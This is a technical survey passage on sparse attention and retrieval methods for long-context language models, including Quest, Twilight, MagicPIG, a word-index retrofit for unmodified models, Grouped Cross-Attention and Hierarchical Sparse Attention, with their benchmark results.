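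Top-p selection requires more information than top-k. A selector can find the top 256 tokens just by ranking tokens correctly, but it needs their actual attention weights to determine when the chosen tokens hold 90% of the total, and Quest's bounds don't provide those weights. Twilight therefore works in two steps. A selector such as Quest first picks a large set of tokens, typically a quarter of the text. Twilight then estimates the weights in that set from a copy of the keys stored at four bits per number, and keeps the smallest subset whose weights add up to at least $p$. The copy makes the cache an eighth larger.

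Twilight's second step calculates attention weights only over the tokens Quest selected in the first, so the threshold applies to the total weight of those tokens. If Quest missed an important page, the second step can't detect the omission, and the error limit no longer holds for the full text.

On RULER, at lengths from 16K to 96K tokens, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 88.2 with full attention. With Quest, it averaged 77.8 when reading 4% of the tokens and 81.6 when reading 8%. Adding Twilight to Quest raised the score to 86.7, though some of that gain must come from the larger set of tokens that Quest selects first in that setup. The gap between Quest and full attention was wider on GSM8K, a school mathematics test with much shorter prompts. Accuracy there was 36% with Quest reading 128 tokens, compared with 77% with full attention. Applying top-p to all the tokens gave 78% while reading 112 tokens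 on average.

*Double-P* (2026) uses the same principle but estimates the mass of whole clusters of keys first, and looks at individual tokens only where needed.

### Which tasks survive

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) is the largest comparison of these methods. It tests six methods on nine models from three families: Qwen 2.5 (7 to 72 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 to 27 billion). The texts had 16K, 32K or 64K tokens, with some runs at 128K. The budget ranged from all the tokens down to a twentieth of them (a sparsity of 0.95). Models had to explain their reasoning before answering, partly because short answers favour methods that read the prompt with full attention.

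Nawrot and colleagues classify their nine tasks by how much of the text the answer depends on (scope) and how hard the relevant parts are to locate (dispersion). Three tasks are questions about one document among many, three come from RULER, and three use generated stories in which a traveller visits cities and trades objects.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Where accuracy suffers |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one passage | SQuAD, QuALITY, TOEFL | Hardly at all, even at 1/20 of the tokens |
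| Several questions at once | Needle test with four keys; 16 questions about a story | Clearly at 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Scattered evidence, or evidence throughout the text | Variable tracking; the object bought just before a given one; most frequent words; chapters without a purchase | With some methods, already at 1/2 to 1/3 |

The average over all nine would hide these differences. A developer who tested only single questions could conclude that a model works with a twentieth of its tokens, then find that it fails at variable tracking even with a third of them.

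The effect of model size varies by task. On two retrieval tasks that all Qwen models solve with full attention, cutting the attention budget to a twentieth lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's score by 20 points and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 50. On variable tracking and story filtering, the large model lost 21 points and the small one only 3, but the small one already scored poorly on these tasks with full attention.

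### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Selection is much harder while a model processes the prompt than while it generates text. During generation, there is one new query at a time, and scoring 4,096 page summaries for it takes little compute. A prompt of 65,536 tokens has 65,536 queries, and scoring every key for each of them would take as much compute as the attention it is meant to replace. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, Nawrot and colleagues add that graphics cards lack software that makes such fine-grained selection faster in practice.

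Methods for reading the prompt therefore share selections among queries, as SE-Attn does. Vertical-Slash picks individual tokens that all queries may read, and adds tokens at fixed distances from each query. It estimates importance from the last few hundred queries of the prompt, which usually contain the question. Block-Sparse gives each group of 16 queries its own selection of 16-token blocks. Neither method was best on every task. Vertical-Slash worked well for finding specific facts, while Block-Sparse did better on tasks such as variable tracking, where different parts of the text need different evidence.

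Of the three methods tested for generation, Quest was the most dependable. The other two, SnapKV and Ada-SnapKV, delete tokens after reading the prompt and did worse overall. But Quest fell behind Ada-SnapKV on RULER's needle test, where the keys and values are random strings. Nawrot and colleagues suggest that random strings produce similar attention keys, which Quest's page-level bounds separate poorly.

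They also tested FlexPrefill, which uses a threshold on attention mass, and found it no better than Vertical-Slash's fixed budget for reading prompts. They suspect attention sinks are the reason. If a sink takes 60% of a head's weight, a 90% threshold still allows the method to skip 10% of the total weight, which is a quarter of the weight outside the sink.

Quest selects from stored vectors that the model computed while processing the prompt with full attention, so its better results don't mean that selection could replace full attention throughout. In variable tracking, for example, the model may have linked A3 to A2 and A1 while processing the prompt, so that the vector for A3 already encodes the number before Quest selects anything.

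### Longer texts

Selecting the same fraction of tokens reduces accuracy less in longer texts. With one twentieth of the tokens selected, models lost about 33% of their full-attention score at 16K tokens, 26% at 32K and 20% at 64K, averaged over all tasks and methods. The trend was the same in all three model families.

To keep the loss near 20%, models needed about a tenth of the text at 16K tokens, a fifteenth at 32K and a twentieth at 64K. The number of tokens needed still rose, from roughly 1,600 to 2,200 to 3,300, so it doubled while the text became four times as long. A model that always reads 2,048 tokens should therefore get worse as its texts grow, though more slowly than the shrinking fraction of the text it reads suggests.

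Nawrot and colleagues offer Herdan's law, which says that new words become rarer as a text goes on, as a possible explanation. The design of the tasks may be a simpler explanation. In the needle test, the model must find four values whatever the length of the text, so a longer text adds only filler, while a fixed fraction gives the model more tokens to find the same four lines.

Selection can be worthwhile even with these losses. At 128K tokens, a larger Qwen model with a small selection budget did better than a smaller one with full attention when both used the same amount of computation, counting calculations and memory reads. The actual running time depends on the software.

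### When the answer is everywhere

*MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan et al., 2024) showed that even exact top-k selection fails on some tasks. With a small fraction of the keys, accuracy held up on needle tests but fell severely on RULER's two word-counting tasks. A more accurate top-k selector could not have helped, because the selection was already exact.

A hypothetical list of 12,000 words shows why. It contains "plum" 6,200 times and "kettle" 5,800 times, and each word is one token. A head can find the more common word by attending evenly to the whole list, since its output is then 51.7% plum and 48.3% kettle. If every "kettle" scores 0.01 higher than every "plum", plum still leads under full attention, with 51.4%. Exact top-k with a budget of 2,048 selects only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, which are all "kettle", so its output is 100% kettle.

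The scores in this example are nearly perfect, and the selection follows them exactly. But the useful information is in the proportions of the whole list, and the highest-scoring tokens are a biased sample of that list. When thousands of tokens hold similar amounts of attention mass, a small token budget always leaves out most of the mass.

Real heads do sometimes spread their attention this widely. Chen and colleagues found that in some layers the top 20% of tokens covered only about 70% of the attention mass. They also argue that sinks make attention look more concentrated than it is, which may partly explain why *Kascade* found that 256 tokens held 95% of the mass in almost every layer and head. The high RULER averages with top-k decoding don't rule out large losses on word counting, because only two of the thirteen tasks test it. A loss of 30 points on both would lower the average by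 less than five.

Chen and colleagues address this by sampling tokens. In the example, a random sample of 2,048 tokens would show the right majority about 95% of the time. MagicPIG uses a hashing scheme that favours tokens with high scores, then corrects the weights for their unequal chances of being drawn. It beat exact top-k on the two counting tasks by up to 3% and 8%. *vAttention* (2025) combines top-k with a random sample of the remaining tokens and lets the user limit the error in each head.

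Sampling becomes unreliable when the token budget is very small. Yu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on seven of the harder RULER tasks at 32K tokens, with selection applied to the question as well. Full attention scored about 87, while MagicPIG scored 51 and vAttention 57 with 3% of the tokens. A fast selector misses some important tokens, and a small sample will usually miss them too.

OpenAttention instead groups the keys into clusters, reads the most important tokens exactly, and replaces the remaining $n$ tokens of each cluster with a single token that has their average key and value. Adding $\log n$ to that token's score multiplies its weight by $n$, so it counts as $n$ tokens. In the word list, one such token for the 9,952 unread words would bring the output back to 51.6% plum. With 1% of the tokens, OpenAttention scored 86.3 on the seven tasks, compared with 87.0 for full attention.

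An average can preserve a proportion but blurs a single fact, so the tokens containing a fact the model must retrieve still have to be among those it reads exactly. At a budget of 5%, replacing vAttention's random sample with averages raised the score from 67.4 to 77.9, and a more accurate selector then raised it to 86.7.

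## A word index that fills a far window in unmodified models

Quest and similar selectors find old tokens by comparing the query with stored keys. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) uses a word index instead. A program looks up the rare words of a question and brings the sentences that contain them back into the model's cache. The model then uses ordinary attention and needs no further training. It can answer from texts much longer than its training length because the program moves the retrieved keys to positions that training covered.

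Oskin tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, which has a training length of 131,072 tokens, and on a full-attention version of Mistral-7B, which has a training length of 32,768. The program is a small extension of llama.cpp, open-source software for running language models.

### Two windows inside the training length

The near window holds the last 8,192 tokens at their true positions. The far window sits behind it and has 16,384 slots, which the program can fill with any older tokens. The model also keeps the start-of-text token and the first 128 tokens of the document, which act as attention sinks and steady the softmax. The furthest slot is 24,707 positions back, within the training length of both models. Each layer therefore reads about 25,000 tokens per step, whether the document has 100,000 tokens or a million.

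In Oskin's program, all layers and heads share one far window, and the program makes a new selection only when the model generates another rare word. With Quest, however, a later layer can select pages using what an earlier layer has retrieved.

### The path of one passage

Suppose a million-token document contains the sentence "The secret code for the Quillfeather is 4402917" at position 50,000, and a question at the end asks for the Quillfeather's code.

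While the model reads the document, each token attends only to the near window and the first tokens. When a sentence leaves the near window, the program copies its keys and values from every layer to the computer's main memory. It stores them exactly and never deletes them. When Oskin capped the store at about half of a one-million-token document, the model found only 8 of 16 needles, because the program could not predict which unused sentences would be needed to answer a later question.

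The program also adds the sentence's rare words to an index. It measures rarity by surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of a word's estimated probability. It estimates each token's probability from token frequencies in the document so far, then adds up the surprisals of the word's tokens. A word enters the index if the total exceeds 15 nats. If "Quillfeather" consists of two tokens that each make up one in 2,000 tokens of the text, its surprisal is $2 \ln 2{,}000 = 15.2$ nats, just enough to qualify. If the estimate is a plain count, a single-token word can't qualify even at one occurrence per million tokens, which gives only 13.8 nats.

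For each word, the index keeps the last 16 occurrences and the sentences around them. Together, the threshold and this limit reduce the number of tokens that one lookup requests in a million-token document from about 200,000 to between 1,700 and 2,800.

Before the model processes the question, the program looks up the question's rare words. It scores each stored sentence $u$ by adding the surprisals of the different question words it contains:

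$$\text{score}(u) = \sum_{w \,\in\, Q \cap u} -\ln p(w)$$

Here $Q$ is the set of indexed words in the question. The program also looks up words from the last 4,096 tokens that occur further back, taking the 32 rarest and giving them half weight. In the needle tests, the retrieved sentences took up only about 1,100 to 3,100 of the 16,384 slots. The program fills the rest with earlier contents of the far window and the most recent tokens beyond the near window.

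The stored key of "Quillfeather" still has the RoPE rotation for its original position $p$. To place it at a new position $s$, the program rotates it by the difference:

$$R(s-p)\,R(p)\,k = R(s)\,k$$

The result is the same as if the key had first appeared at $s$. Values carry no rotation, so they stay unchanged. Rounding errors can build up if the program rotates the same key repeatedly. In a million-token document, the program moves the first tokens about 8,100 times, and with repeated rotation Mistral-7B found only 9 of 16 needles. The model found all 16 when the program rotated the exact stored copy at every move.

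The model then processes the question with the Quillfeather sentence in its far window and begins to answer. If it generates another rare word, the program fetches the sentences for that word, returns to the start of the question, and has the model reprocess the question and the unfinished answer. This takes about 35 milliseconds. In the speed tests it happened at most four times per 128 generated tokens.

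### How the models read distant text

Oskin bases the design on measurements of ordinary attention. One measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B put their attention mass when the model processed 2,048-token pieces of four novels. About 60% of the mass went to attention sinks. Of the remainder, just over half fell on the nearest 64 tokens, 18% on content words further back, and 17% on distant commas, articles and similar tokens. Because the pieces were short, "distant" here means only 65 or more tokens back.

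Most of the benefit from reading distant text comes from a few heads in the middle layers. These heads attend to an earlier occurrence of the current word, and the token that followed it helps predict the next one. Oskin chose 16 such heads using half of the novels and tested them on the other half with a rule that predicts the token following the occurrence they attend to. Adding this rule to a basic word-count predictor raised agreement with the model's top prediction by about 1.6 percentage points. Choosing the most recent occurrence instead gained 0.6 to 0.7 points, and the best rule that used only the text gained just under one. The occurrence these heads attend to therefore depends partly on the scene as well as the word.

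Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, disabled heads in Llama-3.1-8B to test whether the model depends on them, which Oskin did not do. They chose the 16 heads that put the most attention on answers when the model processed the question separately from the text. Disabling these heads lowered the score on a set of RULER-style questions from 82.5 to 54.4, while disabling random heads in the same layers gave a median of 79.3. The 16 heads also looked up the question's tokens in the text, much like the heads Oskin found.

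The match with a distant key relies mainly on the slowly rotating pairs of numbers in RoPE. In Mistral-7B, the slowest of the 64 pairs takes five million tokens to complete a turn. A pair helps a query match a key only while the angle between them is small, roughly below one radian. By that measure, 39 pairs are useful for a key 200 tokens back, but 15 for a key 32,000 tokens back. In an 8,000-token document, these 15 slowest pairs, 23% of the total, supplied 59% of the score of distant keys.

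Slow pairs turn so little that a distant key can change position and still match the query. Oskin changed the positions of distant keys in 25 different ways, one of which gave them all the same position, and Mistral-7B found the needle in all 7,500 trials. This works only up to a distance somewhat beyond the training length. With the needle moved to a distance of 60,000 tokens, the model still found it in 96% of trials, but at 100,000 tokens it did so in only 21%.

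The model could even reproduce seven digits in order when their keys all had the same position. Oskin attributes this to the order entering the keys and values early, while the passage is still near and its tokens attend to their neighbours. This would also help explain how Memorizing Transformers could use retrieved keys without position information. Oskin's evidence comes from the model's weights and from tests with altered positions, not from interfering with the step where the order enters the keys and values.

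### Retrieval before the question's key word

A retrieved passage can be in the cache and still have no effect on the answer. Oskin planted a correct code and three competing codes in the same format, and hid the sentence with the correct code from the model until a chosen moment. Mistral-7B answered 75 of 81 questions correctly when that sentence became visible one token before the question's key word (e.g. "Quillfeather"), but none when it became visible one token after. At 128K tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 7 of 8 correctly in the first case and 0 of 8 in the second.

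A likely reason is that the model identifies the sentence the question refers to while it processes the key word, and later tokens build on that result. In one set-up, the timing mattered less without competing codes, and half of the answers were still correct when the sentence appeared only at the moment of prediction.

This is why the program processes the question again after a late retrieval. In one test, the request included a worked example in the same format as the question, and the program fetched the needed sentence only after the model had generated that sentence's key word. Neither model answered correctly in any of 32 trials. When the program processed the request again, Mistral-7B answered 25 of 32 correctly and Llama-3.1-8B answered all 32 correctly.

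### Words and descriptions

Oskin chose an index of words because the tested models rarely found distant passages except by matching words. In the main experiment, the question either repeated the key word that introduced a code or described the thing without using any content word from the sentence. For instance, the model would have to connect a question about "the pet" to a sentence about a cat. The models had full attention over the document, so no selector could have missed the passage. Each document again held three competing codes.

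| How the question identifies the code | Distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 1K | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description | 5K | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description | 20K | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description | 32K (Mistral) or 128K (Llama) | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
| Exact word | 32K (Mistral) or 128K (Llama) | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The ranges cover versions with and without a worked example. Descriptions worked for at least 89% of codes a thousand tokens back and for at most 16% at the longest distances, while exact words worked almost everywhere. With the 70-billion-parameter model, descriptions still worked for 75% of codes at 20K, and Oskin did not measure distances between 20K and 128K. A larger model may therefore use descriptions well beyond an 8K near window. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filler text also changed between the short and long distances,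 so distance may not account for the whole drop.

A better search alone would not be enough for these models, and moving the correct passage closer did not help. When Oskin placed the passage in the far window, Mistral-7B answered 24 of 25 questions that used the exact word but only 1 of 25 that used a description. In another test, a selector that compared content rather than words put the right passage into Llama-3.1-8B's far window all 27 times, but the model never read the code.

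### Needles, RULER and two-hop questions

The table gives correct answers out of 100, with the result for full attention in brackets. At 128K tokens, Mistral-7B with full attention runs at four times its training length. At one million tokens, the full cache does not fit on the graphics card.

| Test | Model | 32K | 128K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | Mistral-7B | 99 (99) | 100 (0) | 100 |
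| Single needle | Llama-3.1-8B | 99 (100) | 100 (100) | 100 |
| One of three codes | Mistral-7B | 88 (93) | 93 (0) | 99 |
| One of three codes | Llama-3.1-8B | 96 (98) | 94 (87) | 100 |
| Two-hop question | Mistral-7B | 66 (91) | 59 (0) | not tested |
| Two-hop question | Llama-3.1-8B | 87 (94) | 92 (92) | not tested |

A sliding window of 24,576 tokens, about as many as the two windows together, found only 11 of the single needles at 128K, so retrieval accounts for nearly all the success. But these needle tests suit the index unusually well, because every question repeats a rare word from the right sentence and the competing codes belong to other words. In Liu's experiments, the most harmful sentences gave a different code for the same noun, and a word index would retrieve those sentences along with the correct one.

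RULER gives a more mixed picture:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, 128K: word index | Full attention | Near window alone | Mistral-7B, 32K: word index | Full attention | Near window alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 tasks | 70.8 | 69.9 | 14.8 | 67.8 | 75.5 | 23.8 |
| Multi-key needle, version 1 | 99.0 | 87.0 | 8.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 28.0 |
| Multi-key needle, version 3 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 3.0 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 17.0 |
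| Variable tracking | 62.0 | 82.2 | 14.2 | 78.2 | 88.8 | 26.2 |
| Most common words | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.8 | 26.6 | 2.5 |
| Question answering 1 | 41.0 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 37.0 | 39.0 | 19.0 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the word index and full attention have almost equal averages because the index's gains on most needle tasks offset its losses of about 20 points on variable tracking and one question-answering task. Reading fewer irrelevant tokens may explain the gains, since full attention at 128K is close to this model's limit. On Mistral-7B at 32K, the index scored lower than full attention on most tasks, including counting common words.

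In variable tracking, a lookup by the question's words reaches only the first assignment in the chain. Ma and colleagues found the same weakness in their retrieval heads, which never gathered all five assignments of a chain into a selection of 2,048 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B could follow the chain when given every assignment. Forcing all five into the selection raised its score at 128K from 35.8 to 98.8, compared with 60.8 for full attention.

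Oskin's two-hop questions have a similar structure but only one distant link. A nearby sentence might say that the violin belongs to Marchetti, and a distant one might give the secret code for Marchetti. If the question asks for the code of the violin's owner, the model has to find the name before it can use the distant sentence. At 32K, Mistral-7B generated the linking word in 73 of 100 answers with the word index and in 75 with the near window alone, but in 95 with full attention. Oskin concludes that most of the loss comes from limiting the model to the near window as it reads, even though the linking sentence is in that window.

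Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, answered 92 questions correctly at 128K although it generated the linking word in only 52. Looking up rare words from the nearby text probably helped, because it can fetch the sentence about Marchetti before the model starts to answer. This lookup raised two-hop scores by 3 to 13 points. It would not help in the same way if the sentence about the violin were also far away, a case these questions don't test.

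### Other tests without shared words

The best-known test of this kind is NoLiMa (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025), in which the question and the needle share no distinctive words. For example, the text might mention that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question asks who cannot eat brandade, a dish made with fish. At 32K tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 14.2% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 43.2%. In one comparison at that length, accuracy was 98.5% when the question used the needle's own words and 56.2% when it required a single step of association.

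These results agree with Oskin's that shared words help recall, but recall by meaning did not disappear in them, since GPT-4.1 still scored 64.7% at 128K. The tests also differ in difficulty because Oskin surrounds each code with others in the same format.

Ma and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on NoLiMa using several ways of choosing 2,048 tokens, which the model then reread as an ordinary prompt. BM25 is a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Embedding search compares vectors from a separate model trained to represent meaning; here, a second model ranked the results.

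| Text length | Full attention | BM25 | Embedding search | The model's retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8K | 31.7% | 9.0% | 20.7% | 34.8% |
| 32K | 15.5% | 0.3% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| 128K | 1.4% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 5.5% |

Like Oskin's index, BM25 depends on shared words, and it fails almost completely from 32K. The retrieval heads did better, so their keys must carry some associations beyond exact words. *UNREAL* (2026) reports a similar result for another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, whose untrained attention keys and queries found NoLiMa evidence more often than chance. This supports choosing passages by their keys, although recall at 128K was still very low.

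The near-total failure that Oskin measured in three older open models does not extend to all current ones. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended NoLiMa to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens, and asked models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In one version, a second sentence stated the background knowledge needed to connect the question and the needle. Gemini 3 Flash cited each of the two sentences in over 99% of cases and GPT-5 in over 95%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the needle in 65% and the second sentence in 21%. The second sentence probably restores some shared wording, so this version is easier than the original.

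For questions that needed an inference, Banerjee and colleagues had to retrieve over 202,000 characters by embedding search to be sure of including the evidence from a text of a million characters, about a fifth of the text.

### Naming the thing first

Oskin works around the problem by prompting the model to name the thing described before giving the code, which turns the description into a word. With full attention, this raised correct answers from 9 to 56 of 81 on Mistral-7B at 32K, and from 13 to 61 on Llama-3.1-8B at 128K.

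The generated name triggers a lookup in the word index, and the model then processes the question again with the retrieved sentence present. In a test version whose far window held only retrieved sentences, Mistral-7B answered none of the 81 questions correctly without the lookup, 2 with the lookup alone, and 51 when it also processed the question again. With the actual program, it answered only 36 correctly. The program fills spare slots in the far window with recent text, which contained a competing code in 73 of the 81 documents. When Oskin kept those codes out of the far window, the score rose to 45. Llama-3.1-8B was tested on much longer documents, which left few competing codes in the far window, and it answered 50 or 51 correctly.

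The method works only if the model produces the right name, and long reasoning did not reliably produce it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before answering, named the thing in only 13 of 81 cases with the word index and never gave the code. With full attention, it named the thing in 66 cases and gave the code in 43. Reasoning first also reduced its correct answers to questions containing the exact word from 80 to 60.

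### Cost and scope

At 128K tokens, the program reads a prompt 1.85 times as fast as unmodified llama.cpp and generates text about 1.65 times as fast. On shorter texts it is usually slightly slower. It can read a million tokens in about two minutes on a single H200 graphics card, but the stored keys and values take up nearly 130 GiB of main memory.

Oskin found that this could shrink to less than a quarter by keeping only the 28 slowest pairs of each key and storing keys and values at four bits per number. Mistral-7B then lost no answers in 16 tests with two competing codes. With only 15 pairs it lost two, but its average prediction loss changed by no more than a thousandth of a nat, so perplexity would again not have revealed the drop in recall. The program does not yet use this compression.

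Oskin tested the full method on only two models, of seven and eight billion parameters, with short answers and one set of planted items per test. The method requires RoPE on whole keys, so it doesn't work with the compressed attention that DeepSeek uses. Oskin also did not compare it with other training-free systems that retrieve by key similarity, such as InfLLM and ReAttention, or with a far window filled at random. The RULER results therefore don't show whether a word index retrieves better than comparing keys.

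## Grouped Cross-Attention and Hierarchical Sparse Attention: learning what to retrieve

SE-Attn, Quest and the word index all choose old text by rules that training doesn't directly correct. Grouped Cross-Attention (GCA) and its successor, Hierarchical Sparse Attention (HSA), use each chunk's retrieval score as a weight in the attention output. Ordinary next-token training can then raise the scores of chunks that help predict the next token and lower the rest. Small models with these designs have found facts in texts thousands of times longer than their training length, though the researchers first fine-tuned them on the same kinds of test.

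### Why top-k selection leaves the scores untrained

As in SE-Attn, a plain top-k cut gives the retrieval scores no gradient. If a layer reads eight chunks and a relevant chunk ranks ninth, a tiny rise in that chunk's score leaves the prediction unchanged, so training doesn't raise it. The scores of the eight selected chunks get no gradient either, because the layer uses the scores only to select chunks.

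The grouped softmax in Landmark Attention trains its scores, but only on short texts in which the model attends to every chunk. The Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer uses a second language model to label the old chunks that make the next chunk more likely, and trains its retriever on those labels. The second model must already be trained on similar data.

### Grouped Cross-Attention

Hu, Teng and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Length-Generalizable Attention via Causal Retrieval for Long-Context Language Modeling*, a paper first posted in October 2024, keep the top-k cut but continue to use the scores after it. A GCA layer attends to each retrieved chunk separately, with its own softmax, and gets one output $O_k$ per chunk. A second softmax turns the retrieval scores $r_k$ of the selected chunks into weights, and the layer adds up the weighted outputs:

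$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}, \qquad O = \sum_k w_k O_k$$

The output now depends smoothly on every selected score:

$$\frac{\partial O}{\partial r_k} = w_k\,(O_k - O)$$

Raising the score of chunk $k$ moves the output towards what that chunk alone would supply. If this makes the right next words more likely, training raises the score, and the other selected chunks lose weight.

Chunks outside the top $k$ still get no gradient. During training, Hu and colleagues therefore add random noise to the scores before selecting the top $k$, so that lower-ranked chunks are sometimes included. They compute the weights from the original scores. Without the noise, perplexity on books rose from 13.21 to 13.46.

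The model has 12 layers, all with a sliding window of 512 tokens, and the upper six also use GCA. It divides the text into chunks of 64 tokens and retrieves eight at a time. It was trained on texts of 16,384 tokens, or 256 chunks, so it learned to select from far more candidates than Landmark Attention did.

### Retrieving for the next chunk

Each chunk ends with a landmark token, as in Landmark Attention. The model compares the landmark's vector with the summaries of all earlier chunks, and the tokens of the *next* chunk attend to the eight chunks that match best. The selection never depends on tokens that the model has yet to predict, so GCA doesn't have the leak described for SE-Attn.

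Training therefore favours chunks that help with the text to come, even if they don't resemble the text just read. In one mathematics paper, the model retrieved a proposition mentioned in the current chunk and a lemma that only the next chunk uses.

The gain depends on learning which chunks to retrieve. With chunks picked at random, perplexity on books was 13.67, almost the same as the 13.68 for a model with only a sliding window. Contriever, a retriever trained separately to match similar texts, did no better, at 13.69.

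The upper layers can also retrieve twice, three layers apart, so the second search can use what the first one found. Hu and colleagues tested this with a chain of two links, such as "wolf -> lamp" and "lamp -> rain", hidden among other links. The model had to give the path from "wolf". The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models with about 128 million parameters.

| Test | Length | Landmark Attention | GCA, one retrieval | GCA, two retrievals |
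|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 4K | 99.8 | 98.5 | 99.7 |
| Passkey | 64K | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Passkey | 16M | not tested | 100 | 100 |
| Two links | 4K | 88.4 | 33.4 | 84.5 |
| Two links | 64K | 0 | 38.6 | 81.4 |
| Two links | 4M | not tested | 34.3 | 79.4 |

A text of 16 million tokens is about 1,000 times the training length and has roughly 250,000 chunks. Finding the right chunk every time is a strong result, but the test suited the method. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned every model on examples of the same task, for a tenth as many steps as pre-training. They also padded the prompt so that a landmark fell just before the "is" in "The passkey is", which made the model select new chunks right when it needed the number. In ordinary use, a question can end anywhere in a chunk, and the model may have to generate up to 63 tokens using chunks it selected before the question was complete.

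Landmark Attention was trained on only 768 tokens here because it needs full attention during training. Hu and colleagues suspect that its scores also generalise less well because they are trained on one next token at a time, while a whole chunk gives more evidence of what was useful. HSA later returned to selecting chunks for each token and worked on even longer texts, which counts against that explanation.

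Retrieving once per chunk saves a lot of time. With 48K-token prompts and old chunks in ordinary computer memory, GCA took 1.27 times as long per generated token as the sliding-window model. Landmark Attention, which selects chunks for every token in every layer, took 163 times as long.

### A fresh selection for every token

*Random Long-Context Access for Mamba via Hardware-aligned Hierarchical Sparse Attention* (Hu, Leng and colleagues, April 2025) introduced HSA, which keeps GCA's separate attention for each chunk but lets every token select its own chunks. To limit the extra work, the model selects each token's chunks once, halfway up its layers, and all the HSA layers above use that selection. These layers also share one set of stored keys and values.

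HSA gives retrieved chunks no position encoding. Instead, it brings in their order through stick-breaking weights. The selected chunks take turns, starting with the nearest, and each takes a share of whatever weight is left. The share is $\beta_k = 1/(1+e^{-s_k})$, where $s_k$ is the chunk's score, so the weight is

$$w_k = \beta_k \prod_{i<k} (1-\beta_i)$$

In the following invented example, a token has retrieved three chunks, and the middle one is the best match.

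| Chunk | Score | Share of what is left | Weight, nearest first | Weight, highest score first | Weight with a softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Furthest | 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Unassigned | | | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

The nearest chunk takes half of the weight before the middle chunk, the better match, receives any. The middle chunk would dominate only if the nearest one had a clearly negative score. At −4, for instance, the nearest chunk would take only 2% of the weight and the middle chunk would get 86%. The order matters a great deal, and it differs between the HSA papers. The April 2025 paper starts with the nearest chunk, while a later formula starts with the highest-scoring one.

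Stick-breaking also makes it possible to give almost no weight to any of the retrieved chunks. If all three chunks scored −5, their weights would add up to only 0.02, whereas a softmax would give each of them a third.

Hu and colleagues added HSA to Mamba-2, a state space model, and called the result RAMba. They trained the model, which has about 370 million parameters, on texts of 4,096 tokens. It found every passkey in texts of up to 64 million tokens, even though each passkey was a random sequence of tokens instead of the usual number.

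The model's limits were much lower on RULER, even after fine-tuning on RULER tasks. As the context grew from 4K to 256K tokens, accuracy fell from 92% to 63% on single needles and from 95% to 38% on variable tracking. Hu and colleagues report that single-needle retrieval worked only up to 4 million tokens, although the test differed from the passkey task only in the wording of the prompt. Perfect recall at 64 million tokens with one prompt format is therefore weak evidence of recall with another.

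With this design, generating 100 tokens took about three seconds after a prompt of either 4K or 64K tokens. A full-attention model took 2.3 seconds after the 4K prompt and 32 seconds after the 64K prompt.

### The chunk encoder and the bypassing path

RAMba passes each chunk through a small transformer, called the chunk encoder, before storing it. In the encoder, every token can attend to the whole chunk, including later tokens. The encoder's outputs supply the keys and values, and their average supplies the chunk summary. Without the encoder, RAMba's passkey accuracy fell as texts got longer, and its score on variable tracking at 4K dropped from 97% to 58%.

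A likely reason is that the vectors inside a language model serve mainly to predict the next token. The vector at "the code is" may contain a lot about which word comes next but little about what the passage would be useful for later. The encoder can rework the vector to represent that later use.

In October 2025, Leng, Hu and colleagues tested this and two other components in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models*. One is a learned summary token, which they put at the start of each chunk before encoding it. Its output becomes the chunk summary, so the summary no longer has to be an average of vectors that also supply the keys and values.

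The other is a change in how retrieved information joins the rest of the model. In a standard transformer, the output of attention, $H(x)$, is added to the token's current vector $x$ to give $x' = x + H(x)$. A small network $M$ then processes $x'$, and its result is added on top. The bypassing residual path leaves the direct copy of $H(x)$ out of the final sum:

$$x_{\text{standard}} = x + H(x) + M(x'), \qquad x_{\text{bypass}} = x + M(x')$$

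Retrieved information then reaches the upper layers only after $M$ has transformed it. Leng and colleagues expected this to help because the stored vectors come from the middle of the model, while the upper layers work with more processed vectors.

### What the components contribute

They tested these components in models of about 240 million parameters, with a training length of 4,096 tokens and a sliding window of 512. Each token retrieved eight chunks of 64 tokens, or another 512 tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three RULER tasks: finding a single needle, finding two of six needles, and tracking variables.

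| Encoder layers | Summary token | Bypassing path | 4K | 1M | 32M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | 60.9 | 32.7 | 21.0 |
| 0 | no | yes | 78.1 | 63.4 | 39.0 |
| 2 | no | no | 78.1 | 66.3 | 60.3 |
| 2 | yes | no | 84.1 | 70.6 | 56.2 |
| 2 | no | yes | 86.0 | 77.9 | 63.3 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 87.9 | 85.8 | 79.8 |

At 32 million tokens, about 8,000 times the training length, the full model had lost only eight points. Leng and colleagues removed one ordinary layer for each encoder layer they added, so extra parameters don't explain the encoder's effect.

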